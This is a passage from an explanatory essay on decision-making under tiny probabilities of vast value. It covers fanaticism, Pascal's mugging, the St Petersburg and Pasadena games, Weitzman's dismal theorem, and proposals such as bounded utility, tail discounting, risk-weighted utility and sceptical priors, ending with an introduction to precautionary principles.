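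The difficulty arises again when a donor asks what her own contribution will achieve. Suppose she adds $1,000 to Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, which is meant to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, her donation lowers that chance by one in 400 billion. With 5 billion lives at stake, she saves 0.0125 lives in expectation. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that $3,710 spent on bed nets against malaria prevents the death of one young child. At that rate, $1,000 would save about 0.27 lives, over twenty times as many.

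Now suppose that one such catastrophe in a thousand would end humanity. The donor's $1,000 then has one chance in 400 trillion of preventing extinction. Her donation saves 25 lives in expectation if we count the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth, and 250 million if we count 10²³ future people. Her case for choosing AI safety over bed nets therefore does depend on a tiny probability of an enormous good.

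Yudkowsky answers that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar has a tiny chance of making the difference. The same is true of each vote in Harsanyi's ballot example. Yudkowsky would call the reasoning Pascalian only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working. This answer works for a donor who thinks the whole programme has a reasonable chance of success. On these figures, though, spending the full $400 billion has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and it is not obvious whether that is small enough to ignore.

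### Everyone's prospects

Fanaticism strikes most people as absurd at first. Wilkinson gives this reaction little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. But these mistakes do not explain why the mugging still seems absurd to people who have done the arithmetic.

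A better argument starts from what the people affected would want. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 people drowning. A rescuer can either save one of them for certain, picked at random, or take a 1 percent chance of saving them all. The sure rescue gives each person a 0.1 percent chance of living and the gamble gives each a 1 percent chance, so all 1,000 want the rescuer to gamble.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme case with *n* people. If *n* is a million, a health agency can either give one person, picked at random, 10 more years of healthy life, or fund a project with a one-in-a-million chance of giving all million people 11 more years.

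| | Sure help for one | Long shot for all |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of benefiting | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Years gained by anyone who benefits | 10 | 11 |
| Expected total gain in years | 10 | 11 |
| Chance that nobody benefits | 0 | 99.9999% |

Everyone has the same chance of benefiting from the long shot as from a sure benefit to one person picked at random, but the long shot's benefit is larger. By ex ante Pareto, the long shot is therefore better, although it will almost certainly help nobody. If picking the recipient at random makes the sure benefit neither better nor worse, and "better than" is transitive, then a tiny chance of a great good can be better than helping a particular person for certain.

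This argument does not depend on how people feel about risk, since even the most cautious person prefers the same chance of a larger benefit. Egalitarians cannot easily object either, because everyone fares alike under the long shot, however it turns out. Some philosophers think it matters whether the rescuer knows who will be saved. Carlsmith replies that everyone in danger would then have reason to pay to keep the rescuer from finding out.

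Even so, the conclusion is weaker than full fanaticism. Someone who maximises expected average well-being, and thinks there is a limit to how well one life can go, can accept every step without being a fanatic. Full fanaticism requires another premise, for example that adding enough good lives to a worse outcome can always make it at least as good as a better one. The argument also needs *n* people who stand to gain, so with 8 billion people alive, it covers chances only down to about one in 8 billion. Bostrom's figures concern people who may never exist, and it is much less clear that they have prospects that the ex ante Pareto principle can compare.

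### A chain of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas give another argument that leads to fanaticism. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and its probability only 0.1 percent smaller, so she accepts. After 50,000 trades, her ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

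Anyone who thinks she went wrong can either deny transitivity or accept what Beckstead and Thomas call "timidity". If transitivity fails, every trade can be an improvement even though the last ticket is no better than the first. Timidity is the view that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The argument for fanaticism assumes that both views are mistaken.

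There is a strong argument against timidity, though it looks like the easier of the two to accept. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organisers change the mechanism so that a winning draw saves 10,000 people, unless the mechanism fails, which happens 1 percent of the time and saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. They change it again, to save 100,000 people normally and 998 in the same rare failure. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Somebody who thinks that no number of lives can make up for a fall from 10 percent to 9.9 percent must reject one of these changes, though each multiplies the number of people a winning draw normally saves by ten and saves just one fewer person in the rare failure.

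Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to one of two odd results. Suppose a woman would give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough people, but would not give up the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for the same chance of saving any number. Multiplying every outcome by 1,000 then reverses her preference, which is odd if each life counts the same. If instead she would not give up even the smallest certain benefit for that chance, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities for which she prefers a trivial benefit at the higher probability to saving any number of lives at the lower one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism. The first is easier to accept than he suggests, since people whose utility has an upper limit would expect their choices to depend on scale.

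### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

The remaining arguments rely on separability, the idea that a choice should not depend on parts of the world it cannot affect. If the value of the world has an upper limit, how much good anyone can do depends on how close the world already is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas object that a lot of wonderful events long ago in remote galaxies could hardly make ending extreme poverty unimportant.

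Wilkinson's version concerns uncertainty about the past. Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number of people. She rejects fanaticism, so if she knew how much well-being there had been in ancient Egypt, she would save the one life. But she does not know. Suppose her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are unusually likely) with a spread of a million lives.

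The donor's choice affects the chance that the total value of the world, Egypt included, reaches a given level. Saving one life brings the total up to that level only if it would otherwise have fallen short by less than one life. The gamble does so if the total would have fallen short and the gamble pays off. For a level in the middle of the distribution, the probability is about 0.32 in a million for saving the life and 0.5 in a million for the gamble. If the prize is large enough, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every level. The principle of stochastic dominance says that such a prospect is better, so the donor should now take the gamble. Her choice therefore depends on her ignorance about ancient Egypt, even though she can't affect what happened there.

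In Wilkinson's last argument, the donor is instead uncertain about the ancient Indus Valley, and she could remove the uncertainty with years of research. She knows she would choose the sure life whatever she discovered, but stochastic dominance requires her to gamble until she has done the research.

These arguments assume that value is the sum of well-being and that adding the same known amount to every outcome never changes which option is better. They also work only if the donor's uncertainty has roughly the right shape. Wilkinson admits that the donor may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out the extreme values.

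### The St Petersburg game

Fanatics have paradoxes of their own. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, the game saves 2 lives, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. Its expected value is

$$\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac14\times 4+\tfrac18\times 8+\dots=1+1+1+\dots,$$

which is infinite, although three times out of four the game saves no more than 4 people. If it could save at most the 8 billion people now alive, its expected value would be only about 34 lives. The infinity comes entirely from prizes larger than humanity.

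Someone who maximises the expected number of lives saved must prefer this game to saving any finite number of people for certain. But every possible result of the game is finite. Beckstead and Thomas therefore imagine a player with a ticket for one game who could have a ticket for another, independent one. Once she learns her result, whatever it is, she would rather have the other ticket, even though the two were equally good beforehand.

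The problem remains even if we reject expected value. For any prize, a fanatic can find a second prize large enough that a half chance of it is better than the first, then a third large enough that a quarter chance of it is better than the second, and so on forever. The fanatic therefore prefers a game that offers all these prizes at those odds to any of its possible results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with such preferences will sometimes pay to avoid information and make series of choices that leave them certainly worse off.

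The two tickets also weaken Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument. He objects that people who reject fanaticism must make choices they know they would reverse after learning more, but the fanatic with two tickets has much the same problem. Jeffrey Russell showed in a 2023 paper on arguments for fanaticism that the general principles behind the Indus Valley argument and the argument from distant galaxies are inconsistent with fanaticism.

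An example shows the trouble with separability. Suppose that two galaxies each receive the result of a single St Petersburg game, *X*. Now suppose that another coin toss determines their payoffs instead. If it lands heads, galaxy A gets 2 and galaxy B gets 2*X*, and if it lands tails, A gets 2*X* and B gets 2. Each galaxy still has a half chance of 2, a quarter chance of 4 and so on. Since each galaxy's prospects are unchanged, separability implies that the whole is no better. But the galaxies' combined payoff is now 2 + 2*X* instead of 2*X*, however the game and the coin toss turn out.

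Both sides therefore have to restrict separability. Russell found that restricted versions, with some stronger assumptions, can still support fanaticism, but he thought every remaining consistent view was very strange. This makes the separability arguments less convincing than the case of the million patients, which involves only finitely many possible outcomes.

Infinite prizes make the problem worse. In a case Wilkinson calls Dyson's Wager, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or pay for research into computers that might run happy minds forever. Even if the research has only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of success, its expected value is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas call the resulting attitude "infinity obsession". A fanatic considers how likely a finite prize is, but she will give up a sure good for any chance of an infinite one unless she has definitive evidence that it is impossible.

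In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to Beckstead and Thomas. He argues that if formal decision theory leads to paradox, people can do without it, as they have for almost all of history. This is sensible for the St Petersburg game, but a 1 percent chance of human extinction also involves a huge value, and a regulator needs some way to tell whether the theory is still reliable in that case.

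### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists ran into the same problem with losses instead of gains. In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, Martin Weitzman published his "dismal theorem." Under its assumptions, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future.

The theorem combines two ingredients. The first is a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Weitzman argued that limited data produce fat tails. Even if the possible effects of carbon dioxide follow a bell curve, scientists must estimate its width from limited observations, and the true width may be greater than their estimate. Allowing for this gives extreme warming a much higher probability than the best-fitting curve does.

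The other ingredient is the standard utility function. At η = 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much, without limit as consumption approaches zero. If each additional halving is ten times less likely than the one before, it adds only 0.4 times as much to the expected worth of an extra dollar, and the total is finite. If the tail is fat, however, 20 halvings could be only eight times less likely than 10. An extra dollar would be worth about a million times as much after 20 halvings as after 10, so the contributions keep growing and the total is infinite.

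Risk aversion is part of the cause. When η is above 1, utility is bounded above but not below, so a small probability of ruin can still dominate an expected-utility maximiser's decision, even though a small probability of enormous wealth cannot.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise fast enough as consumption falls toward zero. He thought the second condition especially implausible, because it implies that society should spend almost any amount to avoid the slightest chance of losing all its consumption. Asteroids already pose such a risk, and no society spends that much to avoid it. He also found that a climate catastrophe occurred in his own economic model only when temperatures were very sensitive to carbon dioxide, damage rose steeply with warming,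 and governments failed to respond.

The utility function in Jones's model behaves strangely when consumption is near zero. At η = 2, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, so a year at today's level is worth 6. A year at a thousandth of that level is worth −993, whereas extinction counts as zero. The model therefore treats a year of extreme poverty as about 166 times as bad as a year of present life is good. People that poor would soon die, so Nordhaus's objection is convincing.

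Weitzman accepted that the infinite expected loss should not be taken literally, and he made it finite by setting a limit based on the value of civilisation's survival. The expected loss can still depend heavily on that limit and on the shape of the probability distribution's tail, about which there is almost no evidence. Nordhaus's reply does not refute this part of Weitzman's argument.

### A future with no expected value

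An infinite expected value at least favours one option over another. Some gambles have no expected value at all. In the Pasadena game, a player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. The payoff is 2 if this takes one toss, −2 if it takes two, 8/3 if it takes three, −4 if it takes four, and so on, with gains and losses alternating. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\dots$$

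The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order. Taking two losses after each gain, while still using every term exactly once, gives about 0.35. The sum can be any number if the terms are ordered suitably, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that real decisions are like this. He imagines that humanity survives into the very distant future and spreads into clusters of civilisation so far apart that no disaster in one can reach another. Each cluster may die out or found new ones. The more clusters there are, the less likely they are to all die out, and enormous total amounts of life therefore remain fairly probable. Nobody knows whether life in the clusters will be good or bad on average.

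In a simplified version of the model, which he calls the Aquila game, multiplying the size of the future by four only halves the chance of a future at least that large. Each fourfold step therefore contributes twice as much to the expected value as the one before. The good futures contribute plus infinity and the bad ones minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

If an ordinary prospect is combined with any chance of the Aquila game, however small, the expected value of the combination is undefined. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the future resembles the game, no option has an expected value. Someone who relies on expected value alone then cannot say that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two identical breakfasts are equally good.

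Wilkinson considers three objections. The first two are that growth may not be able to continue forever, and that some physical event could destroy every cluster at once. He replies that we do not know either of these things, and that a small chance of being wrong about them is enough for his argument. The third is that future people may be much more likely to be happy than miserable. That makes the good side larger than the bad one, but both are still infinite.

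Putting a limit on the size of the future restores an expected value. In the Aquila game, however, a limit 100 times higher makes the good and bad sides each about ten times larger. If happy futures are slightly more likely than miserable ones, the expected value also grows about tenfold. A regulator's answer would then depend mostly on a guess about the largest possible civilisation.

One alternative is to give each extra unit of value less weight as the total becomes very good or very bad. If the utility function flattens out enough in both directions, the Aquila game has a finite expected utility, and saving the child is better than doing nothing. Wilkinson treats this as a surprising new argument for sensitivity to risk, but he ultimately thinks such sensitivity is unnecessary.

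Wilkinson would rather extend expected value so that it can compare these prospects without aversion to risk. Mark Colyvan's proposal compares two options by adding up the differences between them. Saving the child adds the same amount to every possible future, so it comes out better even if neither option has an expected value of its own. But the proposal cannot compare options that change the chance of extinction, because the difference between a future like the Aquila game and no future at all is undefined. Wilkinson argues that a stronger extension can rank these options too, which would let a total utilitarian stay neutral about risk and still say whether preventing extinction is worthwhile.

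## Proposed limits on the influence of small probabilities

A fanatic will give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one, and a series of such bets can lead to near-certain disaster. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines Satan offering Pascal a game in which Satan tosses a coin every fifty years. Tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, while heads ends the game and creates an enormous number of happy planets. The coin is so biased that the chance of getting heads at least once in 20 million tosses is less than one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), but Satan makes the prize large enough to give the offer a positive expected value. Pascal accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

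Several proposals would let Pascal refuse. They differ in what he has to give up.

### Bounded utility

The simplest proposal puts an upper limit on utility. Suppose the utility of saving *n* people is

$$u(n)=1-e^{-n/1\text{ billion}}.$$

Saving one person has a utility of about one billionth, saving 5 billion has a utility of 0.993, and the utility stays below 1 however many people are saved. A chance *p* of saving 5 billion people has an expected utility of 0.993*p*. That is always better than a chance of 0.99*p* of saving any number of people, which has an expected utility below 0.99*p*.

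This limit on utility stops the mugger, because a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is never worth more than saving about 1,000 for certain, and a chance of one in 10 quadrillion is never worth more than a ten-millionth of a life. The St Petersburg game becomes about as good as saving 30 people. Someone with this utility function also obeys all the axioms of expected-utility theory. Kosonen points out that the standard axioms require a limit on utility, at least when they cover gambles like the St Petersburg game.

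A limit makes sense for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing $1 million for certain over a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a blank cheque, which is reasonable because each extra dollar eventually adds very little benefit. But saving one person does not make the next person's life less valuable. Yet with the function above, once 5 billion people are safe, saving another counts for only 1/148 as much as saving the first.

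Kosonen also shows that if utility is a bounded function of total well-being, maximising expected utility can favour prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose a disease threatens 10 billion people. One treatment is certain to save half of them, picked at random. Another has a 99 percent chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Each person has a 50 percent chance of living with the first treatment and a 99 percent chance with the second, so all 10 billion would choose the second. Yet the first has a slightly higher expected utility, at 0.993 compared with 0.990. Avoiding extinction might be a reason to choose the first treatment, but that treatment would still have the higher expected utility if there were trillions of other people in no danger.

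A lower limit is even harder to defend. If the same function measures the badness of deaths, someone facing the certain death of 5 billion people should prefer a gamble with a 1 percent chance that nobody dies and a 99 percent chance of arbitrarily many deaths. Beckstead and Thomas find this risk-seeking especially implausible, and it would be a terrible policy for an official trying to contain a disaster.

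Bounded utility can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot rule out that someone faked the records of a happy past. Suppose utility depends on the number of good lives in all of history, which is 20 billion if the records are genuine and 1 billion if they are fake. An extra good life is then worth about 180 million times as much if the records are fake. If the chance of fakery is one in a million, a policy that adds one good life only if the records are fake is better than one that adds 100 only if they are genuine.

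The 1 billion in the formula is also arbitrary. If it were 1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance could be worth up to a million lives instead of 1,000.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. If the threshold is one in 10,000, Pascal can ignore both the mugger and Satan.

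If people ignore small probabilities, which risks they ignore depends on how they divide up the outcomes. *Summary*, an outline of Kosonen's work on the far future, contrasts extinction from a pandemic this century with extinction from an asteroid on 4 January 2055. Only the pandemic is probable enough to count, but any broad risk is made up of narrow ones. A 1 percent chance of extinction this century averages about one in 3.7 million for each day, so someone who considers the days separately would ignore the whole risk. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a person will get a random length of extra life between zero and one year. Every exact length has a probability of zero, so no outcome counts.

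Small risks also add up. Suppose a regulator approves 20,000 chemicals, each with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of causing a disaster. Every one of these risks is below the threshold, but the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

The regulator could avoid this by judging all the approvals together. But then its verdict on a chemical depends on whether it considers that chemical alone or as one of 20,000, which is the same problem as with the asteroid.

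Another problem is that the rule treats a free improvement as worthless. If two vaccines are identical except that one also has a one-in-a-million chance of ending another disease, the rule ranks them equally. Monton would use the ignored chance to break ties. That works here, but if the better vaccine cost one cent more, there would be no tie, and the rule would favour the cheaper one.

### Tail discounting

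Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version called tail discounting. A decision-maker ranks an option's possible results from worst to best, sets aside the 1/10,000 of the probability at each end, and takes the expected value of the rest, using the ends only to break ties. Dividing a result into smaller parts does not change its rank, so tail discounting avoids the asteroid problem.

Tail discounting has little effect on arguments about extinction. It ignores only a hundredth of a 1 percent chance of extinction, for example. *Summary* concludes that tail discounting does not undermine the case for prioritizing the far future.

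In an earlier example, a $1,000 donation had one chance in 400 trillion of preventing extinction. Tail discounting does not ignore this donation, because the rule depends on how likely each outcome is, and it counts both extinction and a long future if both are likely enough. A donor who wants to avoid basing the decision on 10¹⁶ future lives will need a different rule.

The threshold itself causes two problems. The rule ranks a one-in-9,900 chance of saving one person, just above the threshold, over a one-in-10,100 chance of saving everybody alive, just below it. For probabilities just above the threshold, the rule is also almost as extreme as fanaticism, since it ranks any sure good below a one-in-9,900 chance of a large enough one.

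*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that people who ignore small probabilities violate both independence and continuity. A trader can therefore exploit them with a money pump, a series of offers that gets them to pay for something they could have had for free.

Suppose a donor ignores chances below a certain threshold. She can save 100 people for certain or take a one-in-5,000 chance of saving 2 million. That chance is above her threshold, so she prefers the long shot. Now suppose she will face this choice only if she first wins a lottery with a 10 percent chance of success. Before the lottery, the long shot has only a one-in-50,000 chance of saving anyone. This is below her threshold, so she ignores it and prefers the 10 percent chance of saving 100 people. But she knows that if she wins, she will take the long shot. She should therefore pay someone to remove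 that option, even if the money could have saved nine people. She could get the same result without paying by choosing to save the 100 if she wins.

One way to avoid the money pump is resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and sticking to it. The donor would have to turn down the long shot after winning the lottery, even though she thinks at that point that it is much better. Kosonen considers several such responses but still regards this money pump as a difficult challenge.

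### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's theory changes the weight of every probability, not just the smallest. If an option's outcomes run from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

$$u(x_1)+\sum_{k=2}^{n} r\bigl(P(\text{at least } x_k)\bigr)\,\bigl[u(x_k)-u(x_{k-1})\bigr].$$

The formula starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the chance of getting at least that much. The function rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives the worse outcomes more weight.

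In the first driverless-car example, permission has a 90 percent chance of saving 100 lives and a 10 percent chance of losing 300, while restriction has the same chances of saving 50 and losing 50. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and a utility of 1 per life, permission scores −300 + 0.81 × 400 = 24 and restriction scores −50 + 0.81 × 100 = 31. A cautious regulator should therefore choose restriction, although permission has the higher expected value.

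This theory also allows a common pattern of choices that expected-utility theory forbids. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, describe it using a small benefit, set here at 1, and a large one, set here at 10. A cautious person may prefer the small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 98 percent chance of the small benefit, a 1 percent chance of the large one and a 1 percent chance of nothing. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble scores only 0.98.

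If the 98 percent chance of a small benefit that both options share is replaced with a 98 percent chance of nothing, the choice is between a 2 percent chance of the small benefit, which scores 0.0004, and a 1 percent chance of the large one, which scores 0.001. The same person now prefers the gamble. This violates independence, because changing something common to both options has reversed her choice. The economist Maurice Allais published a famous example of this pattern in 1953, and Mogensen notes that people tend to choose this way.

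Philosophers disagree about whether such people are rational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2020) defends them against Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational.

Either way, the theory does not by itself remove fanaticism. It assigns a chance *p* of a good worth *V* the value *r*(*p*)*V*, which can grow without limit if *V* can.

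For harms, caution increases the influence of small probabilities. If the worst outcome has a probability *p*, its weight is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or about 2*p* when *p* is small. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe counts double, while a one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful outcome counts for a millionth of its usual weight. Buchak has mentioned setting *r* to zero for very small probabilities, but then her theory would share the problems of ignoring them.

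### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

This difference between tiny chances of good and bad outcomes has an alarming consequence for longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future is the most urgent priority. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, painlessly. A year of extremely happy life has a utility of 1, so a billion such years for 10 billion people have a utility of 10¹⁹. The last column of the table shows the weights for *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5.

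| Future | Utility | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so by expected value the Happy Future Fund does as much good as adding a billion years of extremely happy life. But after the adjustment, the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one. The middling futures do not add enough to make up the difference, so the cautious donor should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

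The caution involved is fairly ordinary. Someone with an exponent of 1.5 values an even chance of 100 units at about 35 units for certain. With Pettigrew's figures, the recommendation changes from preventing extinction to hastening it when the exponent rises above about 1.41. A donor who values the even chance at 40 units should therefore try to prevent extinction, and one who values it at 35 should try to hasten it.

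Pettigrew finds that his conclusion holds under large changes in the chance of extinction and in how much the charities can affect it. It is more sensitive to the value of the happy future. If art, science and other achievements made that future three times as good, the donor with an exponent of 1.5 would switch to the Happy Future Fund. At 1.6, even an eightfold increase would not be enough. Pettigrew does not tell anyone to fund extinction. He expects many readers to conclude instead that something is wrong with longtermist values, and says he does not know which conclusion to draw.

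Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that a donor who fears a miserable future should work on preventing it, for example by opposing permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of a miserable future by making happy or middling futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. People want children, so a realistic attempt would involve something like engineered diseases, nuclear war or dangerous AI, any of which could leave survivors in misery.

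These are good reasons not to fund extinction, but they do not show that Pettigrew's ranking is wrong. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that their reply leaves open whether early extinction would be better than late extinction if those were the only options. Pettigrew also extends his argument to donors who are not themselves cautious, on the grounds that the people affected are cautious. Both Mogensen and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject this step.

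They give a stranger example involving two planets. There is a 70 percent chance that civilisations everywhere become utopias, worth 100 per planet, and a 30 percent chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², one planet's future scores −2, so a cautious humanity would choose extinction. It could go extinct now, or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it end civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting seems better, because the other planet's future is also a bad gamble.

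But going extinct now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, which reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. Under the theory, humanity should therefore not gain an ability that it would want to use, which is a reason to doubt the theory as well as the argument for extinction.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a much less demanding theory, in which rational people must reject stochastically dominated options but may choose freely among the rest. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

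Considered alone, this rule permits far too much. A 99 percent chance of saving a million people does not dominate saving one person for certain, because the sure rescue has a higher chance of saving at least one. Tarsney answers that nobody who cares about the total value of the world makes such choices in isolation, because that total also includes distant places and times, about which people are very uncertain. As in Wilkinson's example of ancient Egypt, adding this uncertainty can make a gamble dominate a sure rescue.

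Suppose the value of everything else in the world, measured in lives, follows a curve that falls off exponentially on both sides of its middle. Moving *s* lives further from the middle makes a total about 2.7 times less likely. If the background does not depend on the choice, a chance *p* of saving *V* people dominates saving one person for certain when

$$p\left(1-e^{-V/s}\right)\ \ge\ 1-e^{-1/s}.$$

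The table uses a spread, *s*, of a million lives.

| Chance of success | Lives needed to match one sure life in expected value | Lives needed for the gamble to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | about 105,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 500,000 | about 693,000 |
| 1 in 2 million | 2 million | no number is enough |

For ordinary gambles, dominance and expected value lead to nearly the same choices. Once the chance of winning is below about one in a million, a person may refuse the gamble no matter how large the prize. The inequality is the same as for the bounded utility function above, with *s* in place of 1 billion. But when a gamble fails the test, bounded utility forbids it, whereas Tarsney's rule permits accepting or refusing it.

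This result is attractive because it recovers much of expected value from a principle that almost everyone accepts. But the probability below which a person may refuse a gamble depends on how uncertain she is about things she cannot affect. If her uncertainty about the world's total spans 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's estimate for a long future on Earth, she must accept some gambles with chances close to one in 10 quadrillion. Taking astronomically large futures more seriously therefore leaves people less free to refuse such gambles.

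The same freedom that allows someone to refuse to pay Pascal's mugger also allows her to give him everything she has. The background uncertainty also has to be independent of the choice, which is hard to assume for a project to prevent extinction, because such a project may change most of what is uncertain.

### Sceptical priors

The last proposal is to keep the decision rule but question the probabilities. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence for it. If few projects have enormous effects, the prior for such an effect should be low, and an estimate of one is more likely to be a mistake.

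Suppose the true effects of similar projects follow a bell curve around zero with a spread of σ lives, and an analyst's estimate, *x*, has a typical error of τ lives. After combining the two, the expected effect is

$$x\times\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

Suppose σ is 10 and the error is as large as the estimate, as it might be for a speculative technology. An estimate of 10 lives then becomes 5, an estimate of 100 becomes about 1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.1. Beyond a certain point, a larger estimate makes the project look worse. This result depends on larger estimates being less reliable. If the typical error were always 10 lives, an estimate of 1,000 would become 500.

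Comparing many projects creates a related problem. Suppose 100 projects would each save 10 people, and the estimates of their effects have independent errors of about 10 lives. The highest estimate will be about 35 on average, so a donor who believes it will expect three and a half times as much good as the project would do. The donor can correct for this by moving every estimate toward the average, and the least reliable ones furthest.

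An argument about influence goes further. If one person's decision controls the fate of a trillion others, at most about one person in a trillion can be in that position. Before seeing any evidence, Pascal should therefore assign a probability of at most about one in a trillion to being that person. If the mugger promises to help ten times as many people, his claim becomes ten times less credible, so the expected benefit stays the same.

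Evidence can still outweigh a sceptical prior. If Pascal finds evidence that is a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, his probability rises to about one in a million, and the expected benefit rises to a million lives.

Sceptical priors can also be too sceptical. The eradication of smallpox saved many millions of lives, and an analyst who used the bell curve above would have thought it almost impossible. Anyone who applies the argument about influence to all future people would have to doubt that the present generation can affect 10¹⁶ later lives, even though people alive now could clearly start a nuclear war.

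A sceptical prior is probably the best starting point for most claims about new technologies, because the evidence is usually weak and using such a prior does not require a new theory of choice. But it does not help when the odds are known, as in a draw from an urn or the St Petersburg game.

### What each proposal gives up

Harsanyi's theorem needs completeness, independence and continuity. A utilitarian who drops one of them needs a different argument for adding up well-being, such as the theorems of McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas.

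| Proposal | Treatment of a tiny chance of a huge good | Principle given up |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Limits its value | Each additional life counts the same, and ex ante Pareto |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Counts it as zero | Independence, continuity, and the principle that a free extra chance of a good is an improvement |
| Tail discounting | Uses it only to break ties | Independence and continuity |
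| Risk-weighted expected utility | Reduces its weight without limiting its value | Independence |
| Stochastic dominance | Permits people to accept or refuse it | Completeness |
| Sceptical priors | Lowers its probability | No axiom, but credibility must fall at least as fast as the promised effect grows |

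## Precautionary principles and the dispute over their consistency

Precautionary principles call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has established its cause or likelihood. Most of the proposals for limiting small probabilities, by contrast, aim to stop a tiny chance of an enormous good from settling a decision. Governments have written precautionary principles into environmental treaties since the 1980s. Critics say that the weak versions are empty and the strong ones are self-contradictory.

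### Three wordings

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations agreement on the environment. It bars governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Governments can still refuse to act for other reasons, such as a measure costing too much.

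Scientists, lawyers and campaigners drafted a stronger version of the principle, the Wingspread Statement, at a conference in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if the science of cause and effect is incomplete. It does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. The statement also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry out the activity.

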